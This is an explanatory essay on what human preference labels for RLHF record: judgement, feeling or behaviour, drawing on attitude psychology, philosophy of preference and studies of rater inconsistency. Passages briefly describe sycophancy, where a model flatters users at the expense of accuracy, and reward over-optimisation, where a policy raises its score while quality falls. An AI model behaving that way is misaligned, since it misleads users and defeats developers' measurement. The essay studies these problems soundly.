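# Judgement, feeling or behaviour: what preference data for training AI should capture

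## What a preference label records

Preference data are records of which AI responses people favour. Developers use them to train chatbots and other AI models, and to compare models. Most come from raters, people who compare or score responses, usually for pay. Others come from users, who are talking to the product for their own purposes. The main training method that relies on these records is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, one model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and another learns to produce responses that the first scores highly.

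A single record begins with a small task. Lambert gives an example in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. In February 2025, Lambert asked two chatbots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in rhyming couplets, and its fish lives in a small round bowl, insists that the world is vast and finds new joys every day. The other plays on the joke about the goldfish's three-second memory, which makes each circuit of the bowl feel new, and its fish wonders whether the day will bring fresh flakes or a castle. A rater would then have to decide which poem is better.

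A rater comparing two poems can't look up which is better. They might pick the one in couplets because its metre is steadier or because it made them smile. Either way, the dataset records only the prompt, the two texts and which one the rater picked.

### From a comparison to a trained model

In the sequence that Lambert sets out, developers usually teach a model to follow instructions before they train it on preferences. The model writes two or more responses to a prompt, and a rater compares them. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a five-point scale from a strong preference for A, through a tie, to a strong preference for B. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties. Its raters could also add notes and rate the whole conversation. Developers commonly reduce the scale to a binary signal, chosen or rejected, which discards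 much of this detail. "Chosen" is also relative, so a wrong answer can be chosen if the rater finds the other one more wrong.

The next stage is the reward model, which learns from these pairs to give any response a numerical score. For the step from comparisons to scores, RLHF borrows a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, as the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* recounts. Each response has a score $r$, and the gap between two scores fixes the probability that people prefer one response to the other:

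$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose that raters choose response A over response B 75% of the time. The odds are then three to one, and the score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

An even split gives a gap of zero between the two scores, and a 90% majority gives a gap of ln 9, about 2.20. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score has no meaning by itself.

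Training penalises the reward model for bad predictions. The penalty for each pair is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the votes split three to one for A, the average penalty is lowest at a score gap of ln 3. A wider gap would reduce the total penalty on the votes for A by less than it increased the total on the votes for B.

The formula assumes a consistency that people's preferences may lack. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the two gaps add up to ln 9, which means A must beat C 90% of the time. Real preferences can be circular, and according to the same lecture they also drift during labelling and depend on framing. The gap also doesn't measure how strongly each person feels. A gap of 1.10 could come from a group in which everyone leans mildly towards A, or from one in which three-quarters love A and the rest hate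 it.

In the last stage, the developer trains the chatbot itself, which is called the "policy" in reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. No rater reads most of these responses. The reward model stands in for the raters, so the policy learns to supply whatever swayed their choices. If the developer optimises too hard for the score, it keeps rising while what it is meant to measure gets worse, a problem known as over-optimisation.

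### Thinking, feeling and acting

Social psychologists have a standard way to sort what can sway a choice like the one between the goldfish poems. In 1960, Milton Rosenberg and Carl Hovland defined an attitude as a predisposition to respond to a class of things cognitively, affectively and behaviourally (reprinted in Pratkanis, Breckler and Greenwald, *Attitude Structure and Function*, 1989). Cognition covers beliefs and judgements. Affect covers feelings, which researchers describe by valence (good or bad) and arousal (calm or excited). Behaviour is what the person does. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, give the example of a supporter of the Dutch football club PSV Eindhoven who calls the team the best, goes to a game, and shows joy when PSV scores.

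Rosenberg and Hovland also tied each component to its own kind of evidence, according to Simply Psychology's *Components of Attitude*. They counted stated beliefs and perceptual judgements as evidence of cognition, bodily reactions and reports of feeling as evidence of affect, and both overt acts and statements of intent as evidence of behaviour.

*Empirical validation of affect, behavior, and cognition as distinct components of attitude* (Breckler, 1984) used attitudes towards snakes to test whether judgement, feeling and behaviour are three things or one thing under three names. Breckler reasoned that a proper test needs the object of the attitude to be physically present, and needs some nonverbal measures of feeling and behaviour alongside the verbal ones. The first study met both conditions, with a live snake. The correlations between components ranged from .38 to .71, where 0 means no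 relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two components have in common, which was 14% for the least related pair and 50% for the most closely related.

Breckler's second study repeated the exercise with verbal reports alone and no snake, and the correlations rose. Part of the rise probably comes from people keeping their answers consistent with one another, but the measures and the setting changed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. A developer who asks raters to describe their judgement, feelings and intentions in words will probably get answers that correlate more strongly than the judgement, feelings and intentions themselves do. Breckler's specific figures should not be applied to preference data, though, because few chatbot responses frighten anyone the way a snake does, and raters always have the response in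 front of them, whereas the second study had no snake present.

The three-part scheme has had critics for decades. Greenwald, in a chapter of the volume by Pratkanis and colleagues, objects that researchers can treat the same observation, such as an overt act or a stated intention, either as the behavioural part of an attitude or as behaviour that the attitude causes, so the same data can support several different conclusions. Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues (2005), in *Attitudes*, reserve the word "attitude" for the evaluation itself, which interacts with affect, beliefs and behaviour. Their example is a dieter who walks past a bakery and enjoys the smell but remains wary of the cookies. Kaiser and Wilson keep the older view that all three are signs of one hidden attitude, but add that the signs differ in how much they demand of a person. Ticking a box on a survey takes almost no effort,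 while supporting a campaign takes time or money.

Which of these accounts is right matters little for sorting training signals, because under all of them a pleasant feeling, a favourable judgement and an act that involves sacrifice are different pieces of evidence, and one can occur without the others.

### Where the available signals fall

The table places the signals that developers collect, or could collect, next to the component that each comes closest to.

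| Signal | Closest component | Why the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Cognition | The choice may rest on a feeling |
| Written reason | Cognition | The writer may not know what decided the matter |
| Thumbs up or down | Cognition or affect | One click can mean "correct", "useful" or "I enjoyed that" |
| Heart emoji | Affect | It is an act that expresses a feeling, and may be mere politeness |
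| Facial expression | Affect | A frown can be concentration, and a smile can be for show |
| Brain signals | Affect | Attention and mental effort also alter them |
| Return visits | Behaviour | People come back out of habit or need as well as liking |

Meta has trained a chatbot on heart emojis, which are hard to classify as either feeling or behaviour. Someone has a warm reaction, decides to show it and taps the screen. The tap is behaviour, but developers are interested in the feeling behind it.

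Pairwise choices also fall in different parts of the table. A rater who works through written criteria before choosing gives something close to a considered judgement, a verbal evaluation after reflection. A visitor to a public website who glances at two answers and clicks on the livelier one produces a record in the same format. According to Lambert, the image generator Midjourney shows several pictures for each request and uses the one the user selects to fine-tune its models. The user may have decided which picture to use without considering which was better.

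### Component, timing and person

Arguments about preference data often fail to distinguish which component (judgement, feeling or behaviour) a signal measures, when someone measures it, and whose reaction it is, although these vary independently.

Timing is the easiest to confuse with the component, because feelings seem quick and judgements slow. Immediate feedback is any evaluation a person gives before the consequences of a response are known, however long they think about it. A doctor who spends half an hour checking medical advice against guidelines is still giving immediate feedback. Hindsight judgement is a verbal evaluation given after the consequences are known or someone has simulated them. Feelings can also come late, as when a user feels relieved or foolish a month after taking the advice.

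It matters who gives the label because raters and users have different stakes in the response. Lambert notes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular language models. Many products now also show ordinary users pairs of answers. A paid rater who compares two replies to a stranger's question about a divorce isn't going through it, so the rater's smile or boredom, though a real reaction, may be a poor guide to the stranger's.

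That distance can be useful because praise sways a rater less when it is aimed at somebody else. Lambert reports an open question, inspired by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses. Separating the two jobs might reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. This is hard in long conversations, however, because the next message has to follow on from the chosen answer in real time. Lambert also observes that developers often don't think to include sycophancy in the criteria they give raters, so better instructions may not catch it.

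### What existing datasets encode

Preference datasets usually record which response was chosen, but not what drove the choice. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) tried to recover some of this information from seven widely used datasets. For each pair, they converted both responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network breaks its input into a limited set of recurring features, here 32 per dataset, with about four active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant. Predictions based on these features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

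The datasets recorded conflicting preferences. On Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusing the request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. In HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Developers commonly mix such datasets in training, so they may be training models on contradictory signals.

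These patterns carry over into reward models. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena, and it scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would give 25%. After they reversed the labels on 1,000 pairs in which people had voted against refusals, the score rose to 46.2%, with no loss on the other abilities they tested.

The responses offered also limit what a label can record. In PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets with many contributors, annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from one model prompted for four answers with diverse values, and these differed in content. If both responses in every pair take a secular view, adding more raters won't reveal whether people prefer secular or traditional responses.

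All these effects are correlations, and the obvious explanation for them can be wrong. In Community Alignment, responses that stressed environmental sustainability did 34 points worse, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model might still learn to penalise it on all prompts, including those where it is relevant.

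The votes against refusals are ambiguous too. Visitors may have judged the refusals unhelpful, or they may just have been annoyed. Written reasons narrow the possibilities somewhat. In 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment, 60.4% of the annotators' explanations matched at least one of the active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Movva and colleagues found this surprisingly high, since explanations are often brief and people describe their own reasoning poorly. But an annotator who writes that the bullet points were better has named a property of the text without saying whether they approved of it, enjoyed it or both.

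## The case for considered judgement

A developer could ask the annotator who preferred the bullet points whether they approved of them or enjoyed them. Defenders of considered judgement think the developer should train the model on the approval.

People asked for a verbal judgement can approve of an unwelcome truth. For example, a user might ask a chatbot whether to put their savings into a café and get two replies, one calling the plan courageous and the other pointing out that the projected sales wouldn't cover the rent. The blunt reply may leave the user deflated, and they may close the app. If a researcher then asks which reply was better, the user can still pick the blunt one, because it was true and they needed to know. A researcher who recorded only smiles or return visits would probably count that reply as a failure.

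Judgements also come with reasons that other people can check. Suppose a rater prefers a medical answer because it gives the right dose, and a pharmacist then shows that the dose is wrong. The rater now has a reason to withdraw the label. Nobody can correct an involuntary reaction such as a wince in this way, although the belief behind it may be false. With written criteria, raters also know what to consider before they start. If two raters disagree, the developer can find out whether they read a criterion differently, noticed different things in the text or weighed the same things differently.

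### What makes a judgement considered

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of considered judgements in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he described them as judgements people make when the usual causes of error are absent. He excluded any judgement that someone makes hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or with something to gain from the answer. Rawls was writing about justice, but his conditions carry over fairly well to rating chatbots. A paid rater who compares two replies to a stranger's message is usually calm and gains nothing from favouring either one. The conditions fit less well when raters are paid by the task, because they gain from being quick.

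In Rawls's account, people compare their considered judgements with general principles and revise whichever seems less credible until the two fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium. A developer can revise written criteria in the same way. If the criteria favour short answers and careful raters keep preferring longer ones that include a safety warning, the criteria may need to change. But raters' labels can test the criteria only if the raters do more than work through them as a checklist. In an earlier paper, "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951), Rawls excluded judgements that people reach by consciously applying a principle, because such judgements can't be evidence for the principle.

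In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true preferences. Manifest preferences are those their behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind. Someone who votes for a reply without knowing that its statistics are invented has a manifest preference for it, but probably not a true one.

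Every preference label is a manifest preference, even one that follows an hour of reflection. Defenders of judgement can claim only that information, time and calm bring the label closer to the true preference. Knowing how the advice turned out should bring it closer still, which is the idea behind hindsight judgement. But nobody can observe a true preference, which is a problem for Harsanyi's standard. A developer that overrides users' choices on the grounds that they would choose differently if they knew more may just be imposing its own opinion. Written reasons give some protection, since users can dispute them.

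The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks one option against another, and total because it reflects everything the person considers relevant. People often say that they would prefer to stay at home but have promised to go out. In Hausman's sense, they prefer to go out if they rank it higher after taking the promise into account.

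This account answers the objection that judgement ignores feelings. The would-be café owner can count their disappointment against the blunt reply and still rank it higher, because losing their savings would be worse. Hausman also argues that choices alone don't reveal preferences, because choices depend on beliefs too. For example, a user might follow a chatbot's legal advice only because they think a lawyer has checked it.

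The account also sets a high standard. A rater with two minutes for two long answers is unlikely to consider everything relevant. A form with one score for accuracy and another for tone collects partial evaluations, which someone still has to weigh against each other.

### When giving reasons changes the preference

In some well-known experiments, reflection made judgements worse, although it should improve them if any of the arguments above is right. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences for strawberry jams with experts' ratings. The students tasted five jams of varying quality, according to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Half of them then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the control group explained why they had chosen their university major. Then everyone rated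 the jams. The control group's rankings correlated at 0.55 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.11 for the students who gave reasons.

The psychologists' explanation is that people often don't know what causes their reactions. When asked for reasons, they come up with ones that are plausible and easy to put into words, such as how chunky the jam is, and then adopt the attitude those reasons imply.

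Wilson and Schooler's second experiment is closer to what raters do. In it, 243 students chose among college courses they might take. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did. Wilson and Schooler concluded that evaluating many attributes can make the options seem more alike. Many written criteria require raters to evaluate responses this way, scoring each one on accuracy, tone, completeness and so on. A rater who finds some merit under every heading may give two responses similar totals, even if one is plainly better.

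Agreement with experts is a doubtful standard for matters of taste, though. Someone who loves the jam that experts rank last hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues acknowledged this problem in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993) and used people's own later satisfaction as the standard instead.

The researchers showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia, one at a time. Two were reproductions of a Monet and a Van Gogh, which had been popular in a pretest. The other three were humorous, including one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. After rating the posters, each woman learned that she could take one home as a thank-you. She chose alone, from bins of rolled-up posters, so the experimenter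 couldn't see which one she took.

In the control group, 20 of 21 women (95%) took an art poster, compared with 14 of 22 (64%) among those who had given reasons. Most of the women preferred an art poster, such as a Monet, to a humorous one, such as a cat on a rope, but their reasons suggest that the humorous posters were easier to praise in words. On average, they found about twice as many reasons to like a humorous poster as to dislike it, whereas the numbers were closer for the art posters.

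An experimenter telephoned the women about 25 days later and reached 40 of them. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it and planned to keep it, how much they liked it and what price they would sell it for. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied than the control group, by about half a standard deviation. They had rated their posters at least as highly as the control group when they chose them, so the difference seems to have developed afterwards. Wilson and colleagues think that the reasons faded from memory and the women went back to their usual way of seeing posters.

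That explanation fits the reason-givers who took humorous posters better than it fits those who took art posters. The second group was also less satisfied than control women who took art posters, although they had made the usual choice. The data can't settle this, because only six reason-givers with humorous posters answered the follow-up, and the women chose their type of poster rather than being assigned one.

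The poster study is the closest to a replication of the jam result, and Wilson and Schooler both worked on it. The MIT Press Reader article, which is sceptical of claims that people decide better without thinking, raises two problems with the jam experiment. Participants' reasons matched their ratings very closely, perhaps because they wanted to look consistent. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions, so they may have mixed up their memories of the flavours. In an early version, five people gave reasons straight after each jam and agreed with the experts more, but five is too few to show anything.

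A related claim is that unconscious thought leads to better choices than deliberation. In a study published in *Science*, 60% of participants who solved anagrams before choosing picked the best of four cars, compared with 25% of those who had thought about the choice. Many researchers later failed to reproduce this advantage. In an experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether they had deliberated or not. This counts against the claim, but it doesn't refute the jam and poster results, which concern the effect of putting reasons into words.

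Giving reasons can reduce a bias. In *Reasons for the Referent*, Hodges asked students to compare two courses or two candidates for student government. In such comparisons, the features found only in the second option usually have too much influence. Students who listed reasons before rating the options showed less of this bias, apparently because they considered the distinctive features of both. Raters who read response A and then response B face a very similar task.

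Defenders of judgement can therefore accept the jam and poster results but argue that they apply only in some cases. Wilson and colleagues themselves say that reasons mislead people only when the reasons that come to mind conflict with their initial reaction. They doubt this would happen with a can opener, which people like for reasons they can easily state. Among women with little art training, those who gave reasons scored 0.75 standard deviations lower on later satisfaction than the control group. Among women with more training, the gap was 0.16. The difference between these gaps was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with an earlier study in which giving reasons changed the views of people who knew little about politics but not those of knowledgeable people.

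Checking a dose or a piece of code is more like judging a can opener, while choosing between two poems about a goldfish is more like judging a Monet. A rater who has to justify choosing one of the poems may favour the one with the steadier metre because metre is easy to name. A developer could reduce this risk by recording the choice before asking for the explanation. Criteria written in advance by people who know the subject might also do less damage than reasons raters make up on the spot. None of these experiments tested that, and the result for students who evaluated every attribute of their courses is a reason to doubt it.

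### Labels without a stable preference behind them

A more basic objection is that raters may have no preference that a label could record. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their earlier and later answers to some of them had little relation. Many respondents seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same thing happens in preference data, particularly on questions of value. They distinguish four types of response, illustrated below with examples from PRISM, whose participants scored model responses from 1 to 100. Each row shows the scores that one person gave to the same model response on different occasions.

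| Type | What lies behind the score | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only the need to answer | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question |
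| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection: 63 and 85 | Train on it |

To tell the types apart, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether a rater gives the same answer when an item is repeated later, when it is reworded, and when the two responses appear in reverse order. They also check whether the rater takes a coherent position across different items about the same value. These checks can't detect that one rater always reads "helpful" as "informative" while another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", because each rater is consistent. A developer would have to find this out another way, for instance by interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria.

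In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These shares don't measure how common each type is in PRISM as a whole, because the search excluded everyone who was consistent.

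Some of the 44 may not be failures. PRISM participants scored up to four answers to their opening prompt together. The same person might give a greeting 50 next to three equally good greetings and 100 next to three broken replies, even if what they want from a greeting hasn't changed.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how wording affects ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They compared ratings for three pairs of prompts that one of the researchers judged to be the same request in different words. People's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. Large gaps were much rarer for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives (5%) than for the reactor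 prompts (24%).

The paper's most quoted results are about removing inconsistent raters. According to the abstract, this flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts the average rating by more than 13 points. The detailed results support weaker claims. The 13.19 points are the gap between raters of above-average consistency, who rated prompts as more harmful, and the other raters. If the two groups contributed equally, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

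The 18.6% comes from a simulation in which five raters at a time voted on each prompt. Compared with votes drawn from all the raters, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Out of 150 prompts, 17 would be 11% and the two counts together would be 18.7%, so the 18.6% may be their sum. Since using only the less consistent raters also flipped verdicts, some of the flips probably come from changing who votes and have little to do with the quality of their judgements.

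The measure of consistency used for both results is also open to question. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared the variation in each person's ratings within a theme with the variation across random sets of prompts. By this measure, a person who rates mild and severe requests within a theme differently will look less consistent than someone who rates them all alike. So inconsistent raters may have appeared more permissive partly because people who draw such distinctions are more permissive. Most people's ratings varied less within themes than across random sets, which suggests that they were responding to the content of the prompts.

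Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many RLHF tasks probably rest on stable preferences, particularly when one response is clearly better than the other. This is more an expectation than a finding, and one of their own examples fits it badly. A rater scored the same accurate explanation of geocaching rules 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. The expectation is still plausible, and it would cover much of what developers ask raters to do.

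For harder questions, defenders of judgement can reply that forming a preference on the spot isn't a fault in itself. If a preference is a total comparative evaluation, as Hausman holds, people often can't have one until they see the options. Rawls also expected judgements to change under reflection. Whether variation in a judgement is a problem depends on its cause. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on that preference can be reasonable. They object when the variation comes from wording or presentation order, which a model shouldn't learn from, or when the person has no preference.

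Developers could check for this at modest cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that removing or down-weighting raters who fail such checks produces a better reward model.

The evidence also concerns a weaker kind of judgement than the one Rawls and Harsanyi had in mind. PRISM's scores are overall impressions that people gave during a conversation. If these scores are unstable, that could be an argument for more reflection and clearer criteria. A heart emoji or a smile can also vary from one day to the next, so these signals would have to pass the same tests.

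### What people say they value and what they reward

Even stable judgements would be a poor guide if people didn't know what they valued. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to compare what people said mattered to them with the responses they scored highly. The participants were crowdworkers recruited from many countries in late 2023. Before talking to any chatbot, they rated how important it was for an AI model to be factual, safe, creative and so on. Each then had about six conversations, scored the responses, and described how well their favourite opening response did on the same qualities. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses.

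To compare priorities with scores, Chen and colleagues first measured each quality in the text. They counted numbers and capitalised words for factuality and informativeness, counted phrases that express caution for safety, and measured the variety of the vocabulary for creativity. If the factuality measure works, people who care more about factuality should give a larger bonus to responses that score highly on it. On average across the seven qualities, stated priorities made almost no difference. For each standard deviation increase in priority, the bonus for a response one standard deviation higher on the text measure grew by 0.09 points on the 100-point scale, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

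The effect rose to 0.93 points when Chen and colleagues replaced the text measures with other people's perceptions. For each response, they averaged other participants' views of the model that wrote it, such as how factual or safe they had found its answers. The effect vanished when they matched each priority with the wrong quality, for example by pairing the importance of safety with perceived creativity. People who said they valued a quality tended to favour models that others found strong on it.

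A measurement mismatch is therefore a plausible explanation for the first result. A false answer can be full of dates and names, and a correct explanation may contain neither, so someone who values factuality and consistently rewards it would show no particular preference for numbers and capital letters. Chen and colleagues found that the factuality measure was almost unrelated to how factual participants thought a response was, and that the count of cautious phrases was almost unrelated to how safe they thought it was. If participants had lacked self-knowledge, better measures of these qualities should have made little difference.

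Other explanations are possible. Averages over many people are less noisy than a measure of a single text, so they would show a real link more clearly even if the text measures targeted the right qualities. The averages also describe models, not individual responses, and participants rated these qualities only in responses they had chosen. Models that people rated highly on one quality were usually rated highly on the others too. When Chen and colleagues removed this general reputation, the effect fell to 0.29 points but remained statistically significant.

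Length mattered far more than any of this. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more points, although the survey had never asked about length. Participants sometimes raised it in their written feedback. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. The relative importance they had assigned to the seven general qualities didn't predict this change in weight. Specific criteria, such as whether an answer is too long, may therefore capture more of what people want than broad ones such as helpfulness.

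People's explanations for individual choices are harder to interpret. Someone who said they chose a response for its factuality usually also rated it as factual, but the reasons people gave had little relation to the measured features of the text. People gave their reasons and ratings together, after choosing, so the two may agree partly because people wanted to be consistent, as may have happened in the jam study. The reasons were still fairly stable, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between random halves of a person's conversations, so most people were probably not answering at random.

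A model trained on everyone's ratings correctly predicted which of two responses a person would prefer 65.8% of the time, and adding the person's stated priorities produced no detectable improvement. Adding written feedback from the person's other conversations raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's ratings, with no information about individuals, raised it by 1.11 points. Even sincere statements of general values may not be a substitute for judgements of actual responses.

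## The case for felt reactions

A person's judgement of a response can leave out how the response made them feel. Two users might both rate a chatbot's correct answer about a tax form as "good", although one felt relieved and the other felt talked down to. Defenders of felt reactions think developers should record that difference. It matters to the users, and it may help developers predict what other people will want from a response.

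### Feeling as part of what is good for someone

Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), used "utility" to mean a thing's tendency to produce pleasure or prevent pain. He held that the value of a pleasure depends partly on its intensity and duration. Economists later came to use "utility" for whatever ranking a person's choices reveal, without reference to feeling. A preference label records utility in this later sense.

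In "Back to Bentham?" (1997), Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin gave the two meanings separate names. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, and experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels. They built up the experienced utility of an episode from its moments. If $u(t)$ is how good the person feels at time $t$, with zero as neutral, the total for an episode lasting from 0 to $T$ is the area under the curve:

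$$U = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt$$

Suppose a user spends eight minutes mildly irritated with a chatbot, at −1, and then two minutes delighted when it finally fixes their spreadsheet, at +3. Multiplying each feeling by its minutes gives −8 + 6 = −2, so on balance the conversation felt bad. The user may still give a high rating if asked at the end, because the delight is more recent.

An experiment published by Kahneman and colleagues in 1993 shows how far choices can depart from this total. They asked 32 volunteers to hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about a degree. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one, plus some milder pain. Asked to choose one trial to repeat, 22 of the volunteers (69%) chose the longer one, apparently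 because they remembered how it ended and gave little weight to how long it lasted. Anyone who treated those choices as preference labels would conclude that the longer trial was better.

The argument requires only that, if two replies are equally true and useful, the one that leaves the user feeling better is better for them. Other things can matter too, so the would-be café owner may still be better off for reading the reply that deflated them.

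Momentary feelings may not always be a better measure than overall judgements. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) reviews studies that compared people's reports of their feelings during particular episodes of the day with a single overall judgement of their lives. The episode reports should be less prone to memory errors, but the overall judgements usually agreed at least as well with other evidence, such as the opinions of people who knew the participants.

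The welfare argument also applies mainly to users, because a paid rater's boredom doesn't make a reply worse for the person who asked. For raters, the case for recording feelings depends on whether those feelings are evidence of something their judgements don't capture.

### Reactions that come before reasons

In "Feeling and Thinking" (1980), the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that people often like or dislike a thing before they have worked out what they think of it. An experiment he published with William Kunst-Wilson the same year supports this. They showed people irregular octagons for a thousandth of a second each, then presented each octagon next to a new one. Participants correctly identified the octagon they had seen before 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing, but they chose it 60% of the time when asked which they liked more. None of them could have given the true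 reason for that preference, because they didn't know they had seen the shape.

Richard Lazarus, another psychologist, objected that an evaluation can be fast and unconscious and still count as thinking. Much of the dispute was about how to define cognition. For preference data, it is enough that people can have a preference whose cause they can't report. But the participants liked the octagons because they had seen them repeatedly, regardless of the shapes' merits. Raters who have read the same stock phrase many times might warm to it in the same way.

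A felt reaction can also have detail that a label lacks. A thumbs-down on a 500-word answer doesn't show which sentence annoyed the reader, but a continuous record of feeling might. Feelings vary in strength, so measuring them could help distinguish mild agreement from a sharp split, which a Bradley-Terry score gap can't do. Recording a reaction before asking for reasons would avoid the distortion found in the jam and poster studies.

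### Forecasts from brain activity

All this has much practical use only if people can't always report what their feelings contain. The best evidence that they sometimes can't comes from neuroforecasting, in which researchers scan the brains of a small group of people and use the scans to forecast what a much larger public will do.

In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people while they decided whether to fund documentary films on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. For each of 36 projects, participants saw a picture for two seconds and a description for six, then answered yes or no. The researchers gave each person $5 and carried out one of that person's decisions at random, so a yes could cost real money. Afterwards, participants rated how much they liked each project, how likely they thought it was to succeed and how it had made them feel. Weeks later,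 18 of the 36 projects had reached their funding targets.

A statistical model using the participants' own ratings classified 86.4% of their decisions correctly, compared with 57.8% for one using brain activity, and combining the two brought no improvement. But activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that responds to the prospect of reward, reliably distinguished the projects that reached their targets on the website from those that didn't. The group's average choices and ratings, including the ratings of feeling, did not reliably distinguish them. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which researchers associate with weighing different considerations, predicted the participants' own choices but not the outcome on the website.

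Genevsky and colleagues explain this by the order of events. The accumbens responded first, and they interpret its activity as an early emotional reaction that people largely share. The prefrontal activity came later, when each person brought in considerations of their own. Someone might feel briefly excited about a film on wolves and then decline because they never watch documentaries. Their choice includes that personal consideration, which is little help in predicting what anyone else will choose.

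Tong, Acikalin and colleagues (2020), in *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market*, applied the same idea to YouTube. They scanned the brains of 40 people watching 32 short science and nature videos, and could analyse the data from 36 people. Participants had to watch the first four to eight seconds of each video and could then skip the rest. Brain activity in the opening four seconds explained 28% of the variation in how often the public viewed the videos. Neither the participants' earlier choices of what to watch nor their ratings of how they felt explained any of it. However, the participants' own viewing explained 35% of the variation in how much of a video the public watched before leaving, while brain activity explained 16%.

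Both papers also report how often each kind of data correctly classified a project or video, for example as funded or unfunded. In the first row, the figure for choices is also based on ratings of liking and likely success.

| Outcome | Choices or viewing | Ratings of feeling | Brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter funding, 30 people | 52.9% | 51.8% | 59.1% |
| Kickstarter funding, replication with 32 people | 55.8% | 55.2% | 61.1% |
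| How often the public viewed a video | 53.1% | 43.8% | 68.8% |
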